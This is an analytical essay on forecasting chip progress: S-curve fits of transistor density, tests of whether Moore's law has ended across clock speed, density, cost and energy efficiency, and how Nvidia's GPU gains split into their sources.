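| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | TSMC | 21.1 | 815 | 26 | 22 |
| Intel Lakefield, main die | 2020 | Intel | 4.05 | 82 | 49 | 46 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | TSMC | 54.2 | 826 | 66 | 46 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | TSMC | 80 | 814 | 98 | 76 |
| Nvidia B200, each of two dies | 2024 | TSMC | 104 | at most 858 | at least 121 | 126 |

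Nvidia has not published the area of the B200's dies, but a lithography machine cannot expose more than 858 square millimetres at once, so the density is at least 121 million transistors per square millimetre.

Within a year, in 2014, Intel's Core M exceeded the ceiling by almost 60%, far outside the confidence interval. Intel made that chip in its own factories, so a change of manufacturer cannot explain the failure. Lakefield, also from Intel, reached five times the ceiling, and the H100 nearly ten times. Burg and Ausubel themselves mention a chip that contradicts the ceiling, the Wafer-Scale Engine made by the start-up Cerebras, citing its 1.2 trillion transistors as an example of demand from AI. Its area is 46,225 square millimetres, which gives a density of 26 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as the V100's. eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry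 got?* describes the chip as a gain in die size, not in density.

Burg and Ausubel wrote that another wave was due after the 10 million ceiling. As a "speculative leap", they drew one more S-curve through the midpoints of their six waves. On that curve, density levels off after one or possibly two more waves. Six points are very few for a curve with three parameters, especially when each point is an estimate. eeNews Europe made the claim stronger when it introduced the study as finding six cycles so far and "at least two more".

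Adding a new wave can always explain why density exceeded a predicted ceiling, so the wave model needs a stricter test. Its 2008 curve passes 90% of its ceiling in late 2012. Based on the earlier waves, density should then have stayed nearly flat for at least three years, but Intel doubled its density in 2014. Intel then kept its main products on the same 14 nm process until 2019, so the flat period came one process later than the fit implied.

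eeNews Europe noted that the analysis rests on the roadmap of Intel, which had stalled while TSMC and Samsung kept advancing. In 2018 TSMC was making Apple's A12 phone processor, which had 6.9 billion transistors on 83 square millimetres, or 83 million per square millimetre. This was five times the density of Core M. The long plateau was therefore specific to Intel, like those Christensen found at some disk-drive makers.

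Another test is to extend the waves by their average spacing and height. The midpoints are 8.4 years apart on average, and each ceiling is about 14 times the one before. A seventh wave would have its midpoint in 2016 and a ceiling near 120 million transistors per square millimetre, and an eighth would have carried density past 800 million by 2025. The seventh wave's ceiling is a fair estimate of the density chips reached in the early 2020s, but the figure for the eighth is far too high. Apple's A17 Pro of 2023, one of the densest processors of its time, has 19 billion transistors on about 104 square millimetres, or 183 million per square millimetre.

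Data from the later chips refute the ceiling and, for the industry as a whole, the regular timing of the waves. They cannot refute the looser idea that density rises in bursts, because it allows bursts of any size at any time.

The exponential gave the best forecast, despite having the worst AICc score. Started from the 2013 chip, it comes within 10% of Lakefield's density and is consistent with the B200's. It is too low for most of the chips in between, by up to 36% for Core M. The test is slightly generous because Burg and Ausubel's fitted line ran below the recent data, and starting from the latest value removes that error. Random-walk forecasts also start from the latest value, though, and the doubling time came only from data up to 2013.

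The table mixes processors built for different purposes, so its figures can only rank models roughly. Apple's M1 has about 134 million transistors per square millimetre and Nvidia's H100 about 98 million, even though they are made with closely related TSMC processes. A difference of a third is therefore weak evidence of manufacturing progress, but design choices alone cannot explain the tenfold gap between the H100 and the ceiling.

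### Why a ceiling is hard to estimate early

A logistic curve falls below the exponential it follows at the start by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 1% of its ceiling it is 1% below the exponential, and at 10% it is only 10% below. The logistic is T = K × exp(x) / (1 + exp(x)), where x = r(t − m) is the time from the midpoint multiplied by the growth rate, and the exponential is K × exp(x). Dividing the logistic by the exponential gives 1 / (1 + exp(x)), which equals 1 − T/K, so the shortfall is T/K.

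A 10% gap is smaller than the 17% difference between Intel's two counts for the same chip. A three-month error in the launch date would cause a gap of about the same size at the growth rate of the 2008 curve. In practice the gap is even harder to see, because nobody knows the true exponential in advance, and a fitting program can remove most of the gap by slightly lowering its estimate of the growth rate.

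Suppose density is 1 million today and three forecasters agree on the growth rate, 0.46 a year, but assume different ceilings. Their curves, in millions of transistors per square millimetre, are:

| Years from now | Ceiling of 10 million | Ceiling of 100 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| −5 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 10 |
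| 10 | 9.2 | 51 | 102 |

The three curves barely differ over the past ten years of data, but their forecasts diverge by a factor of 11 within the next ten. The data start to favour one ceiling over another only after growth has visibly slowed, and by then most of the rise is over.

Even a visible slowdown can mislead forecasters about the limit of chip density. Burg and Ausubel's 1979 curve had almost levelled off by the mid-1980s, so a forecaster who fitted it then would have put the ceiling at about 3,200 transistors per square millimetre. The estimate would have been right for that curve, but by 2013 Intel's chips had reached about 2,500 times that density.

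### How accurate S-curve forecasts have been

Simulations can estimate the error in a fitted ceiling when the data really do follow an S-curve. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 curves to artificial data with known ceilings. They found, as a rule of thumb, that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, repeats the rule but gives the confidence as 95%, so the exact confidence level is uncertain.

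The two-curve model was fitted to data that reached 91% of its estimated final ceiling, well past the halfway point. Under this rule, the estimate should have been off by at most about a fifth. Intel's next generation of chips exceeded it by three-fifths, and later chips exceeded it by much more. Noise cannot explain an error that large, so the rule's assumption that chip density was approaching a single ceiling must have been wrong.

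Modis, who estimates he has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to historical data, also warns that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this bias worse. He compensates by fitting several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He considers this within the expected error, but it is in the same direction as the bias.

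In defending S-curves, he argues that a forecast holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of event that already occurred during the period covered by the data. If competitors launched powerful new products throughout that period, another launch does not excuse a failed forecast. New manufacturing processes appeared throughout the chip data, so by his standard a forecast of chip density should already allow for them. A ceiling that holds only until the next process arrives does not meet that standard.

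Forecasts on real data give mixed results. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) fitted S-curves to monthly counts of papers in 148 research fields. They used the first third or the first two-thirds of each series to forecast the next three years. They compared these forecasts with those from ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts each value from recent values and recent errors. The median error was 36% for S-curves and 38% for ARIMA, but the mean error was 985% for S-curves and 50% for ARIMA.

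A few disastrous forecasts caused that gap. When a series had not yet begun to grow, the program often placed the start of an exponential rise just after the last data point, where it did not make the fit less accurate. This is the opposite of the bias Modis describes, but both result from having too little information about the ceiling. Data from before growth starts do not limit the estimated ceiling, and once growth is under way, a small random dip can look like the start of levelling off.

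Glavackij and colleagues generally recommend ARIMA over S-curves, but their results for older fields are more favorable to S-curves. With two-thirds of each series available, S-curves had a mean error of 35% and ARIMA 50% on the smaller set of series that the researchers also used to test a neural network. Chips are a mature technology, so they resemble these cases more than the early ones. However, counts of papers measure research activity, which can fall as well as rise, while the record for chip density only rises.

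Sood and colleagues tested forecasts of performance itself when they compared their Step and Wait model with its rivals. They held back the last five years of data for each of 25 technologies. These are the median errors, on a logarithmic scale, for models that used only past performance:

| Model | Median error |
|---|---|
| Step and Wait | 0.20 |
| No change at all | 0.24 |
| Logistic | 0.27 |
| Exponential | 0.45 |

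The logistic did much better than the exponential but slightly worse than assuming that performance would not change. This result largely reflects the sample, in which many technologies did not improve for years. For chip density, which rose about twelvefold between 2013 and 2022, a forecast of no change would have been the worst available. The logistic also stopped outperforming the exponential when the models could use other information, such as the number of competing technologies. Its median error was then 0.31, compared with 0.30 for the exponential.

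For semiconductor memory, one of the 25 technologies, the logistic had the smallest error of the eight models, while Step and Wait, the best model on average, tied for the largest. The series began only in 2002, which left very few years to fit. Even the logistic's error was 0.65, or nearly a factor of two if the logarithms are natural.

Other comparisons have mostly gone against S-curves. In the studies that Tsai and colleagues reviewed, a model that let an aircraft and its engines influence each other's progress predicted both better than a logistic or an exponential did. The same approach also gave the best predictions for the height of concrete skyscrapers. ARIMA predicted laser patents better than the Bass model, another S-curve. Some of these results deserve less weight, since researchers who propose a new model seldom publish a comparison in which it does worse. The samples can also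 be tiny. One study of light-emitting diodes fitted the S-curves to four yearly observations and tested them on another four.

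## Checking a claim that Moore's law has ended

People use the name "Moore's law" for at least six quantities, from clock speed to the price of a transistor, and these no longer improve together. Clock speeds stopped doubling about twenty years ago, while growth in the number of transistors in a chip package has hardly slowed. Two experts can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the law has ended. Checking such a claim mostly means working out which quantity the speaker means and then measuring it properly.

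### The procedure

1. Name the quantity. If the speaker does not, the evidence offered usually gives it away. A complaint about wafer prices concerns cost per transistor, for example, even if the speaker never mentions transistors.
2. Find the old rate, from a period when nobody disputed the trend, and express it as a doubling time.
3. Measure the present rate on a consistent series, with the same kind of chip and the same rule for choosing chips from start to finish.
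4. Decide whether the claim is that progress has slowed, that it has stopped, or that it no longer pays. "Slowed" means a longer doubling time. "Stopped" means a doubling time above ten years for at least five years. "No longer pays" means that chips still improve but each transistor costs as much as before.

Two data points are enough for a rough doubling time:

D = years between them × ln(2) / ln(later value / earlier value)

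The series should cover at least five years where possible, because new manufacturing processes arrive every two or three years. A short series that begins just after one process arrives and ends just before the next makes progress look slower than it is. Moving the date at one end of a four-year series by six months also changes the doubling time by an eighth.

### Clock speed and single-thread speed

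Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740 kilohertz. Its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) in 2004, an average of one doubling every 2.7 years. The failure of Dennard scaling then held back further increases in clock speed. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) puts the practical limit at around 4 GHz and notes that Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004.

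Twenty years later Intel's fastest desktop processor could reach 6.2 GHz, which implies a doubling time of 28 years. This comparison overstates the growth, because 3.8 GHz was the Pentium 4's normal speed, while 6.2 GHz is a brief maximum for one or two cores. Clock speed has clearly met the ten-year test.

A powerful computer can have a low clock speed, though. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists the processors in the top ten machines of the November 2026 ranking as running at 1.55 to 3.1 GHz. LineShine, the Chinese machine in first place, has the lowest clock speed. Its designers chose many slow cores, 304 per processor, over a few fast ones.

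Single-thread speed measures how fast one core runs one sequence of instructions, and it matters for any program that cannot split its work. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, explains why it used to double with every generation. Faster transistors raised the clock speed by about 40%. Doubling the number of transistors in a core added roughly another 41%, following Pollack's rule of thumb that a core's speed grows with the square root of its transistor count. Together these gave a factor of two. Zhang puts the total gain in the 20 years before 2005 at 1,000-fold, which is a doubling every two years. Horowitz and colleagues found growth of 50% a year, which is a doubling every 1.7 years.

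With clock speeds nearly fixed, only the second factor remains. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, recently ran the new SPEC CPU 2026 test programs on three processors. The fastest core for integer work, in Nvidia's GB10, was 5.5 times as fast as the reference machine, which dates from about 2018. Over seven or eight years, that is a doubling about every three years.

The true rate of improvement is probably slower, because the reference machine may not have had the fastest core of its time. If the best core of 2018 was already twice as fast as the reference, the gain since then is only 2.75-fold and the doubling time is about five years. The results are also unofficial and come from one comparison, so they support only a rough range of three to five years. Single-thread speed is still improving, but much more slowly than it used to.

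### Transistors per chip

A transistor count is easy to inflate because "chip" can mean either a die or a package. Since 2017, Nvidia's largest dies have been close to the limit of 858 square millimetres per exposure. Manufacturers get past this limit by joining several dies in one package and selling it as a single chip.

Nvidia's A100 of 2020 has 54.2 billion transistors on one die, and its B200 of 2024 has 208 billion on two. The count doubled every 2.1 years per package, almost exactly Moore's rate, but every 4.3 years per die. Starting from the V100 of 2017 instead leaves the package figure at 2.1 years but shortens the die figure to 3.0, so the die figure depends heavily on the starting point. Zhang also objects to using counts to claim that chips are beating Moore's law, and calls the effect an illusion produced by multi-die packages and growing dies.

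Going from one die to two doubles the transistor count once, and further doublings require four dies, then eight. Each extra die costs about as much to make as the first. Packaging can therefore keep the transistor count on trend for some time, but it doesn't make the transistors cheaper.

Another common error is to compare the best chips of one period with average chips of another. Two analyses from 2026 use averages and reach opposite conclusions. One of them, The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), is a machine-run analysis that fitted a line to every microprocessor in Wikipedia's list that has a date and a transistor count. The count doubled every 2.12 years between 1970 and 2026. The doubling time was 2.08 years before the list's median year and 2.44 years after it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), since a gap at least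 that large would appear by chance in about one sample in six if the rate had never changed.

The headline's claim that the law "still holds" is stronger than this test can support. A real slowdown can easily fail to reach significance when the data are scattered, and the later chips are very scattered. The line accounts for 88% of the variation in the earlier half but only 35% in the later half, which includes both phone processors and huge server packages. Wikipedia's list also counts all the dies in a package together, which hides part of any slowdown.

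Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, drew the opposite conclusion from better data. In *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, October 2026), he wrote that Moore's law is "definitely slowing" and published a graph of CPU transistor counts from 1975 to 2025. The figures come from the MIT Processor Database, which his consultancy built with MIT researchers. It was officially released on 17 November 2026. According to *MIT processor database just released* (Koomey, 2026), the database is open to the public, covers both CPUs and GPUs, and builds on several older collections, including one from Stanford.

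The database should settle many arguments of this kind, because anyone can now apply the same rule to fifty years of chips. But Koomey's two announcements do not include a doubling time, and the accompanying journal article was still in review in November. The graph shows the geometric mean of each year's CPUs, a regression line through the whole period and a line showing a doubling every two years.

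The geometric mean of transistor counts depends on which chips are released that year. If manufacturers release one processor with 100 billion transistors and one with 10 billion, the mean is 32 billion. If they release one of the larger processors and three of the smaller the next year, the mean drops to 18 billion, although no chip has got worse. The mean describes what a typical buyer gets, but Moore's 1975 forecast was about the most complex chips, so testing it requires a series of only those.

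The regression line is also weak evidence of slowing because it fits a single slope to fifty years of data. If that slope is shallower than Moore's line, growth was slower than Moore's rate on average over the whole period, but the rate could still have been constant. To show a slowdown, an analyst has to fit the early and late years separately, or show that the yearly points fall further and further below the early trend. The database is public, so this would be quick to do, and it would be worth repeating for the densest chip of each year.

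### Transistor density

Measuring density avoids the problem of bigger and extra dies, but node names such as "5 nm" and "3 nm" can be mistaken for dimensions. If they were dimensions, the step from 5 nm to 3 nm would raise density by (5/3)², or 2.8-fold. Apple's M1 of 2020, made on a 5 nm process, has 134 million transistors per square millimetre, and its A17 Pro of 2023, made on a 3 nm process, has 183 million, a gain of 37%. TSMC's *Moore's Law is not Dead*, published in 2019 when the company was announcing an improved 5 nm process, gave the length of a typical gate as about 20 nm.

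The error grows as the numbers in the names shrink. DonanımHaber's *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*, a Turkish report, describes a roadmap that runs to names below 0.2 nm, although the spacing of the finest wires would fall only from 24–26 nm to 12–16 nm. That would raise density about 3.2-fold.

Comparing chips from one designer and one manufacturer gives a more consistent series. Apple's A12 of 2018, also made by TSMC, has 83 million transistors per square millimetre. Between the A12 and the A17 Pro, density doubled every 4.4 years on average, and between 2020 and 2023 the rate was only one doubling every 6.7 years. Intel's chips took an average of 33 months (2.75 years) to double in density between 1973 and 2013. Growth in whole-chip density has therefore slowed on either Apple figure, though the change of manufacturer makes the size of the slowdown uncertain.

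Whole-chip density combines the density of logic circuits, which do the arithmetic, with that of on-chip memory, and the two trends have diverged. This memory, called static random-access memory (SRAM), holds data the processor needs immediately and usually takes six transistors per bit. According to DonanımHaber, logic density rose by about 50% a year between 1998 and 2010, doubling every 1.7 years, and much more slowly afterwards. TSMC advertised a gain of up to 70% from its 5 nm process to its 3 nm process, and products using the two processes appeared three years apart. That implies a doubling about every four years at best.

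The density of on-chip memory has grown much more slowly. TSMC's densest memory cell measured 0.127 square micrometres in its 28 nm process of 2011 and 0.027 in its 7 nm process of 2018, so density doubled every 3.1 years. The cell shrank to 0.021 in the 5 nm process of 2020 and stayed at 0.021 in the main version of the 3 nm process. On published figures, the N2 process, which entered mass production in late 2025, packs memory 10% to 20% more densely. At the rate since 2020, density takes at least 19 years to double. On-chip memory has therefore met the ten-year test since 2020, although chip density as a whole has not.

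These figures are consistent, because a chip with about two-thirds of its area in logic would become 37% denser if its logic became 70% denser and nothing else shrank. That matches the gain measured between the two Apple chips. A claim about density therefore needs to state which circuits it covers. Processor designers who rely on large on-chip memories get far less from a new process than its advertised logic density suggests.

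Zhang gives the present doubling time for density as more than three years, and offers a formula to replace Moore's law. Instead of letting the logarithm of density grow in a straight line, he fits it with

y = a × t / ln(t) + b

where t is the number of years since 1943. The appeal is that growth slows gradually with no ceiling, and he cautiously bets that the formula will hold for another 20 years.

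The curve slows too little to match the recent slowdown, though. Its growth rate is a × (ln(t) − 1) / ln(t)², which falls by only 14% between 1975 (t = 32) and 2022 (t = 79). A doubling time of two years in 1975 would have become 2.3 years by 2022, but Zhang reports three or more. The formula may still fit a long record well, because most of the record is close to a straight line.

### Cost per transistor

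Moore's original claim was about cost. As long as the price of silicon per area stayed flat, every gain in density made transistors cheaper.

Kressel, writing for the OECD, reports that a single transistor sold for $1.00 in 1960 and that a chip with a billion transistors now costs less than $3. The price per transistor therefore halved about every two years for six decades. This compares separately packaged transistors with finished chips and ignores inflation, so it gives only a rough estimate of the past rate and doesn't show the present one. Kressel also dates the first integrated circuits to Intel in 1962, but Intel was founded in 1968.

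Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights who has followed chip economics for over 40 years, argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (October 2025) that transistors have stopped getting cheaper. He writes that wafer cost per unit of area now rises faster than transistor density because manufacturing has become more complex. If so, each new process makes transistors more expensive.

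In an earlier note, *Moore's Law broken?*, Hutcheson calculates that inflation of 4% a year compounds to 8.2% over two years. If density rises only 7% in that time, a transistor costs 1.1% more. Hutcheson considers 8.2% optimistic because general inflation leaves out the cost of the extra steps that each new process needs.

His example doesn't adjust for inflation, however. With that adjustment, the same transistor would be 6.5% cheaper. This weakens the claim that costs are rising, but not the claim that Moore's law has ended, because at 6.5% every two years the real price takes about 20 years to halve.

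Hutcheson also recalls that Moore thought in the 1990s that the law would fail if the cost per area rose by more than 30%. When density doubled, a 30% rise still made a transistor 35% cheaper. With the 37% density gain between Apple's two chips, the same rise would make it only 5% cheaper, so the slowdown in density has removed most of the room for wafer prices to rise.

The evidence for the direction of the change is convincing, but the size of the change is not well established. Manufacturers keep the prices they charge large customers secret, and neither of Hutcheson's notes gives a series of wafer costs in its public summary. A buyer's price per transistor also includes the designer's profit, which is not a manufacturing cost. The fairest conclusion is that the steady fall in cost has ended, and that whether cost is now flat or rising depends on the process and on how one accounts for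 inflation.

### Computations per joule

The energy efficiency of computing has its own trend. Koomey (2011) collected data on computers back to 1946 and calculated how many computations each could perform per kilowatt-hour at full load. Efficiency had doubled every 1.57 years, a trend that became known as Koomey's law.

In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey went back to the same data and found that the doubling time after 2000 was 2.6 years, up from 1.57, which he attributes to the end of Dennard scaling. Over a decade, efficiency grows 83-fold at the old rate and 14-fold at the new one. Writers still quote the old figure as if it were current. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the law as a doubling every 1.57 years, then reports that the trend is flattening as chips approach the practical minimum energy per operation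 of CMOS circuits.

The Green500, which ranks supercomputers by arithmetic operations per second per watt, is the best public series for recent years. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the leading machine's efficiency rose from 4.5 billion in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023. It doubled about every two and a half years, so the rate Koomey found after 2000 held for another decade. The same analysis finds no significant improvement in the last few lists it covers. By November 2025 the record had risen only to about 73 billion, a pace of one doubling in 15 years, but less than three years of data is not enough to show that progress has ended.

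Part of the gain between 2013 and 2023 came from replacing CPUs with GPUs, a change that a machine's owner can make only once. The underlying circuits improved much more slowly. *Exstill* (2026) compares published measurements of the energy that individual operations use in the 45 nm process and in a much later one, the 7 nm process, about ten years apart:

| Operation | Improvement | Doubling time (years) |
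|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.1- to 4.3-fold | 5 to 9 |
| Reading a small on-chip memory | 1.3- to 2.4-fold | 8 to 26 |
| Sending a signal along a wire | less than 2-fold | more than 10 |

TSMC's newest process fits the top row. The Bulgarian article *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете* (Money.bg) reports that N2 circuits use 25% to 30% less power than the previous generation's at the same speed. The two processes are three years apart, so this is equivalent to energy efficiency doubling every six or seven years. The rest of the improvement in whole machines has to come from better design, and it is hard to predict how much useful redesign is left.

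The definition of efficiency can also change the answer. AMD reported that its laptop processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years, which would be faster than Koomey's original law. AMD was measuring typical use, in which a laptop spends most of its time idle, so switching off unused circuits had a large effect on the result. A data centre that runs its chips at full load all day gets little of that benefit.

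A faster chip isn't necessarily more efficient. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out that gains in GPUs have generally come with higher power use and prices. Nvidia's B300 draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as leading Intel and AMD processors of 2025 and costs almost five times as much.

### The results

| Quantity | Old doubling time (years) | Present doubling time (years) | Verdict |
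|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 2.7 (1971–2004) | 28 (2004–2024) | Stopped |
| Single-thread speed | 1.7 to 2 (before 2005) | 3 to 5 (since 2018) | Slowed |
| Transistors per package | 2.0 (1971–2000) | 2.1 (2017–2024) | Hardly changed |
| Transistors per die | 2.0 (1971–2000) | 3.0 to 4.3 (up to 2024) | Slowed |
| Whole-chip density | 2.8 (1973–2013) | 4.4 (2018–2023) | Slowed |
| Logic density | 1.7 (1998–2010) | about 4 (2020–2023) | Slowed |
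| On-chip memory density | 3.1 (2011–2018) | 19 or more (2020–2025) | Stopped |
| Transistors per dollar | about 2 (since 1960) | no steady growth | No longer pays |
| Computations per joule | 1.6 (from 1946) | 2.5 (2013–2023) | Slowed |

The old rate for transistors per die and per package is the same because processors then had a single die.

### Statements by chip makers and analysts

Charles Leiserson, a computer scientist at MIT, said in 2016 that Moore's law was over, according to Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's Law is finally starting to stink*. This was a fair description of Intel, the company most people had in mind, which was then stuck on its 14 nm process. But it was wrong for the industry, since TSMC's customers had five times Intel's 2014 transistor density within two years. Leiserson has also argued that future gains must come from better software and algorithms, his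 own field, which becomes more important if hardware stalls.

In a 2019 post, TSMC argued that Moore's law had not ended. It defined the law as a statement about density and said the company had many years of further shrinking ahead. Chips made since then support the prediction that density would keep rising, but not that it would double every two years. TSMC also wrote that a chip's cost is directly proportional to its area, which would make denser chips cheaper. This holds only while the price per square millimetre stays constant, and Hutcheson argues that it no longer does.

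TSMC had a commercial interest in arguing that Moore's law continues, because it sells access to its newest processes and customers will pay a premium only if they expect a real improvement. The post also counts "system level density", meaning memory and logic packed closely together in one package, and TSMC sells that packaging too. Under this definition, the law could continue to hold long after transistors stopped shrinking.

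In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead. Digital Trends notes that Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, claimed the opposite a few days later. Huang was defending the high prices of new graphics cards, and he argued that wafers had become more expensive and customers should no longer expect chips to get cheaper. Gelsinger was talking about how many transistors a manufacturer could fit into a package. The table supports both claims. Cost per transistor no longer falls steadily, but the number of transistors per package is close to its old trend.

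Each company's definition matched its interests. Nvidia buys wafers and sells finished processors, so rising manufacturing costs are a useful explanation for its rising prices, though higher profits could also explain them. Huang's claim also supports Nvidia's main argument to customers, that specialised chips and software must now provide the speed gains that new manufacturing processes once gave ordinary CPUs. Intel was spending heavily on new factories and trying to attract outside customers to them, which would have made little sense if manufacturing progress were over.

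Gelsinger was more cautious by late 2023, when he said that the golden era of Moore's law had passed and that doubling now took closer to three years. Reports disagree about what was doubling. TechRadar's *Where we stand after 60 years of Moore's Law* refers to transistors, whereas Money.bg refers to the industry's efficiency. Three years is about right, and perhaps a little optimistic, for transistors per die, but too pessimistic for transistors per package. For computations per joule, it is slightly slower than the rate up to 2023. His admission carries some weight because Intel, the company he led, had long promoted the law, but it also made Intel's own delays look like part of an industry-wide problem.

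TSMC at first defended Moore's law but later dismissed the question of whether it had ended. *TSMC Doesn't Care if Moore's Law is Alive or Dead* (Zuhair) quotes an interview in which Kevin Zhang, the company's deputy co-chief operating officer, was asked about the law and answered, "I don't care." He objected that many people define it narrowly, by two-dimensional scaling, and said that performance and power efficiency would continue to improve. TSMC cited a 30% gain in energy efficiency from 5 nm to 3 nm as evidence that its processes were still improving substantially.

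That gain is real but small by historical standards. Under Dennard scaling, each generation cut the energy per switching event by 64%. Kevin Zhang's wider definition is reasonable for a customer who cares about the finished product, but it is of little use for testing whether progress has slowed. "Technology scaling" in his sense has no unit, so no measurement could contradict it. A forecaster should ask what figure would count as failure, and should treat any answer that doesn't give a figure as advertising.

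Hutcheson's 2025 statement is the most precise of the group. He says that only "using scaling to drive cost" has ended, and that a new Moore's law is about using better processes and materials to raise the value of chips. The first claim agrees with the table. The second is about what customers will pay, and he supports it with the growth of demand for AI. High-performance computing, which is largely AI and data-centre demand, accounted for 57% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Strong demand explains why companies keep buying expensive transistors, but it does not make transistors cheaper, and demand could weaken.

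TechInsights makes its money by selling analysis to the chip industry, so Hutcheson has less at stake than a manufacturer. A dramatic title helps sell a newsletter, but he had championed Moore's law for four decades, so the announcement went against his own record.

Koomey's October 2026 verdict, "definitely slowing", agrees with every row of the table except the one for packages. His graph of average transistor counts supports it less strongly than the figures for density and energy do. He doesn't claim that progress has stopped or that it no longer pays. He gave the verdict in a keynote to PDF, which supplies data analysis to chip makers, and argued there that future gains would need changes in technology, organisation and business models. His consultancy has worked for AMD, Intel, IBM and Samsung, among others. Advice on efficiency is worth more when new chips stop improving efficiency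 automatically, but his clients include companies on both sides of the argument, and critics can check his figures in the database.

The same month, MIT Technology Review reached a similar view across several technologies. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026) summarizes the magazine as saying that Moore's law has slowed, Dennard's has ended, Koomey's has begun to slow, and growth in magnetic storage density has become very slow. These claims match the table. The magazine is less persuasive when it cites spending by six large technology companies as the clearest sign of a stall. The companies are on course to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice the previous year's record, which the magazine calls buying performance by brute force.

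That kind of spending would also rise if chips were improving quickly and demand for AI were growing even faster. Moore expected cheaper chips to increase total spending, and for decades they did. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how much computing each dollar bought in 2025 and in 2026, which can't be worked out from total spending alone.

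## Splitting AI chip progress into its sources

Transistor density now doubles about every four years, yet the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.4 years between 2007 and 2025. Designers found other ways to raise speed, some of which worked only once. A forecaster therefore needs a separate S-curve for each source of the gain.

The speed of a chip is a product:

speed = silicon area × transistor density × speed per transistor

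Speed per transistor depends on the clock rate, the share of the chip that does arithmetic, and the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number). Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. If one factor doubles every D₁ years and another every D₂ years, their product doubles every D years, where 1/D = 1/D₁ + 1/D₂. For example, if density doubles every four years and area every eight, the transistor count doubles every 2.7 years. Once area stops growing, the transistor count doubles only every four years, even though density is improving as fast as before.

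### How fast Nvidia's GPUs have improved

Emanuele Del Sozzo, Martin Fleming, Kenneth Flamm and Neil Thompson, all at MIT, collected data on 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. They took peak speeds mainly from Nvidia's documents, so their results describe chips under ideal conditions. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity over time and converted the slope into a doubling time, first for the fastest GPU of each year and then for the whole range.

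| Quantity | Doubling time, all GPUs (years) | Doubling time, fastest each year (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| 32-bit speed | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 64-bit speed | 2.05 to 3.79 | 2.0 |
| Memory size | 3.29 | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 2.68 |
| Price at launch | 5.03 | 3.39 |
| Power | 15 | 8.45 |

The figure for 64-bit speed is a range because speed grew faster in GPUs with many 64-bit units than in those with few. Prices are the weakest data, because Nvidia seldom publishes them for these chips, and the researchers couldn't find prices for a third of the GPUs.

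The 15-year figure for power is misleading because a standard expansion card can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300 watts. The fastest chips no longer use these cards, and their power rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from the memory beside it, has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. To keep its arithmetic units busy at 16 bits, the A100 of 2020 has to perform about 156 operations per byte fetched, and the B200 of 2024 about 280. Programs that perform fewer operations per byte run below peak speed, so peak figures overstate progress for them.

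A single trend line through 18 years of data also obscures two jumps in speed. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit arithmetic units before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier chips. The P100 of 2016 ran twice as fast at 16 bits as at 32. A year later, the V100 introduced Tensor Cores, units that multiply small tables of numbers in one step, and 16-bit speed rose from 21 to 125 trillion FLOP/s. Excluding these two jumps, speed doubled about every 1.8 years, both from 2007 to 2016 and from the V100 to Rubin, the chip Nvidia announced in January 2026.

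Nvidia can't introduce Tensor Cores a second time, so 1.8 years is a better starting point for a forecast than 1.4. The same leap helps explain why Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed grew by 62% a year, while the research institute Epoch AI found 36%, a doubling every 2.3 years. Epoch AI covered 170 devices from several makers and analysed Tensor Cores separately from ordinary units. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined the two because both kinds of unit compete for space on the same chip. That is reasonable for measuring past progress, but it includes the 2017 leap in the trend.

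### Huang's law

Nvidia claims even faster progress. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* traces the claim to a 2018 speech by Jensen Huang, who said GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold under Moore's law. Doubling every two years gives less than sixfold in five years, so Huang was assuming a doubling every 18 months. A writer at *IEEE Spectrum* named his claim Huang's law, and Nvidia has restated it several times since.

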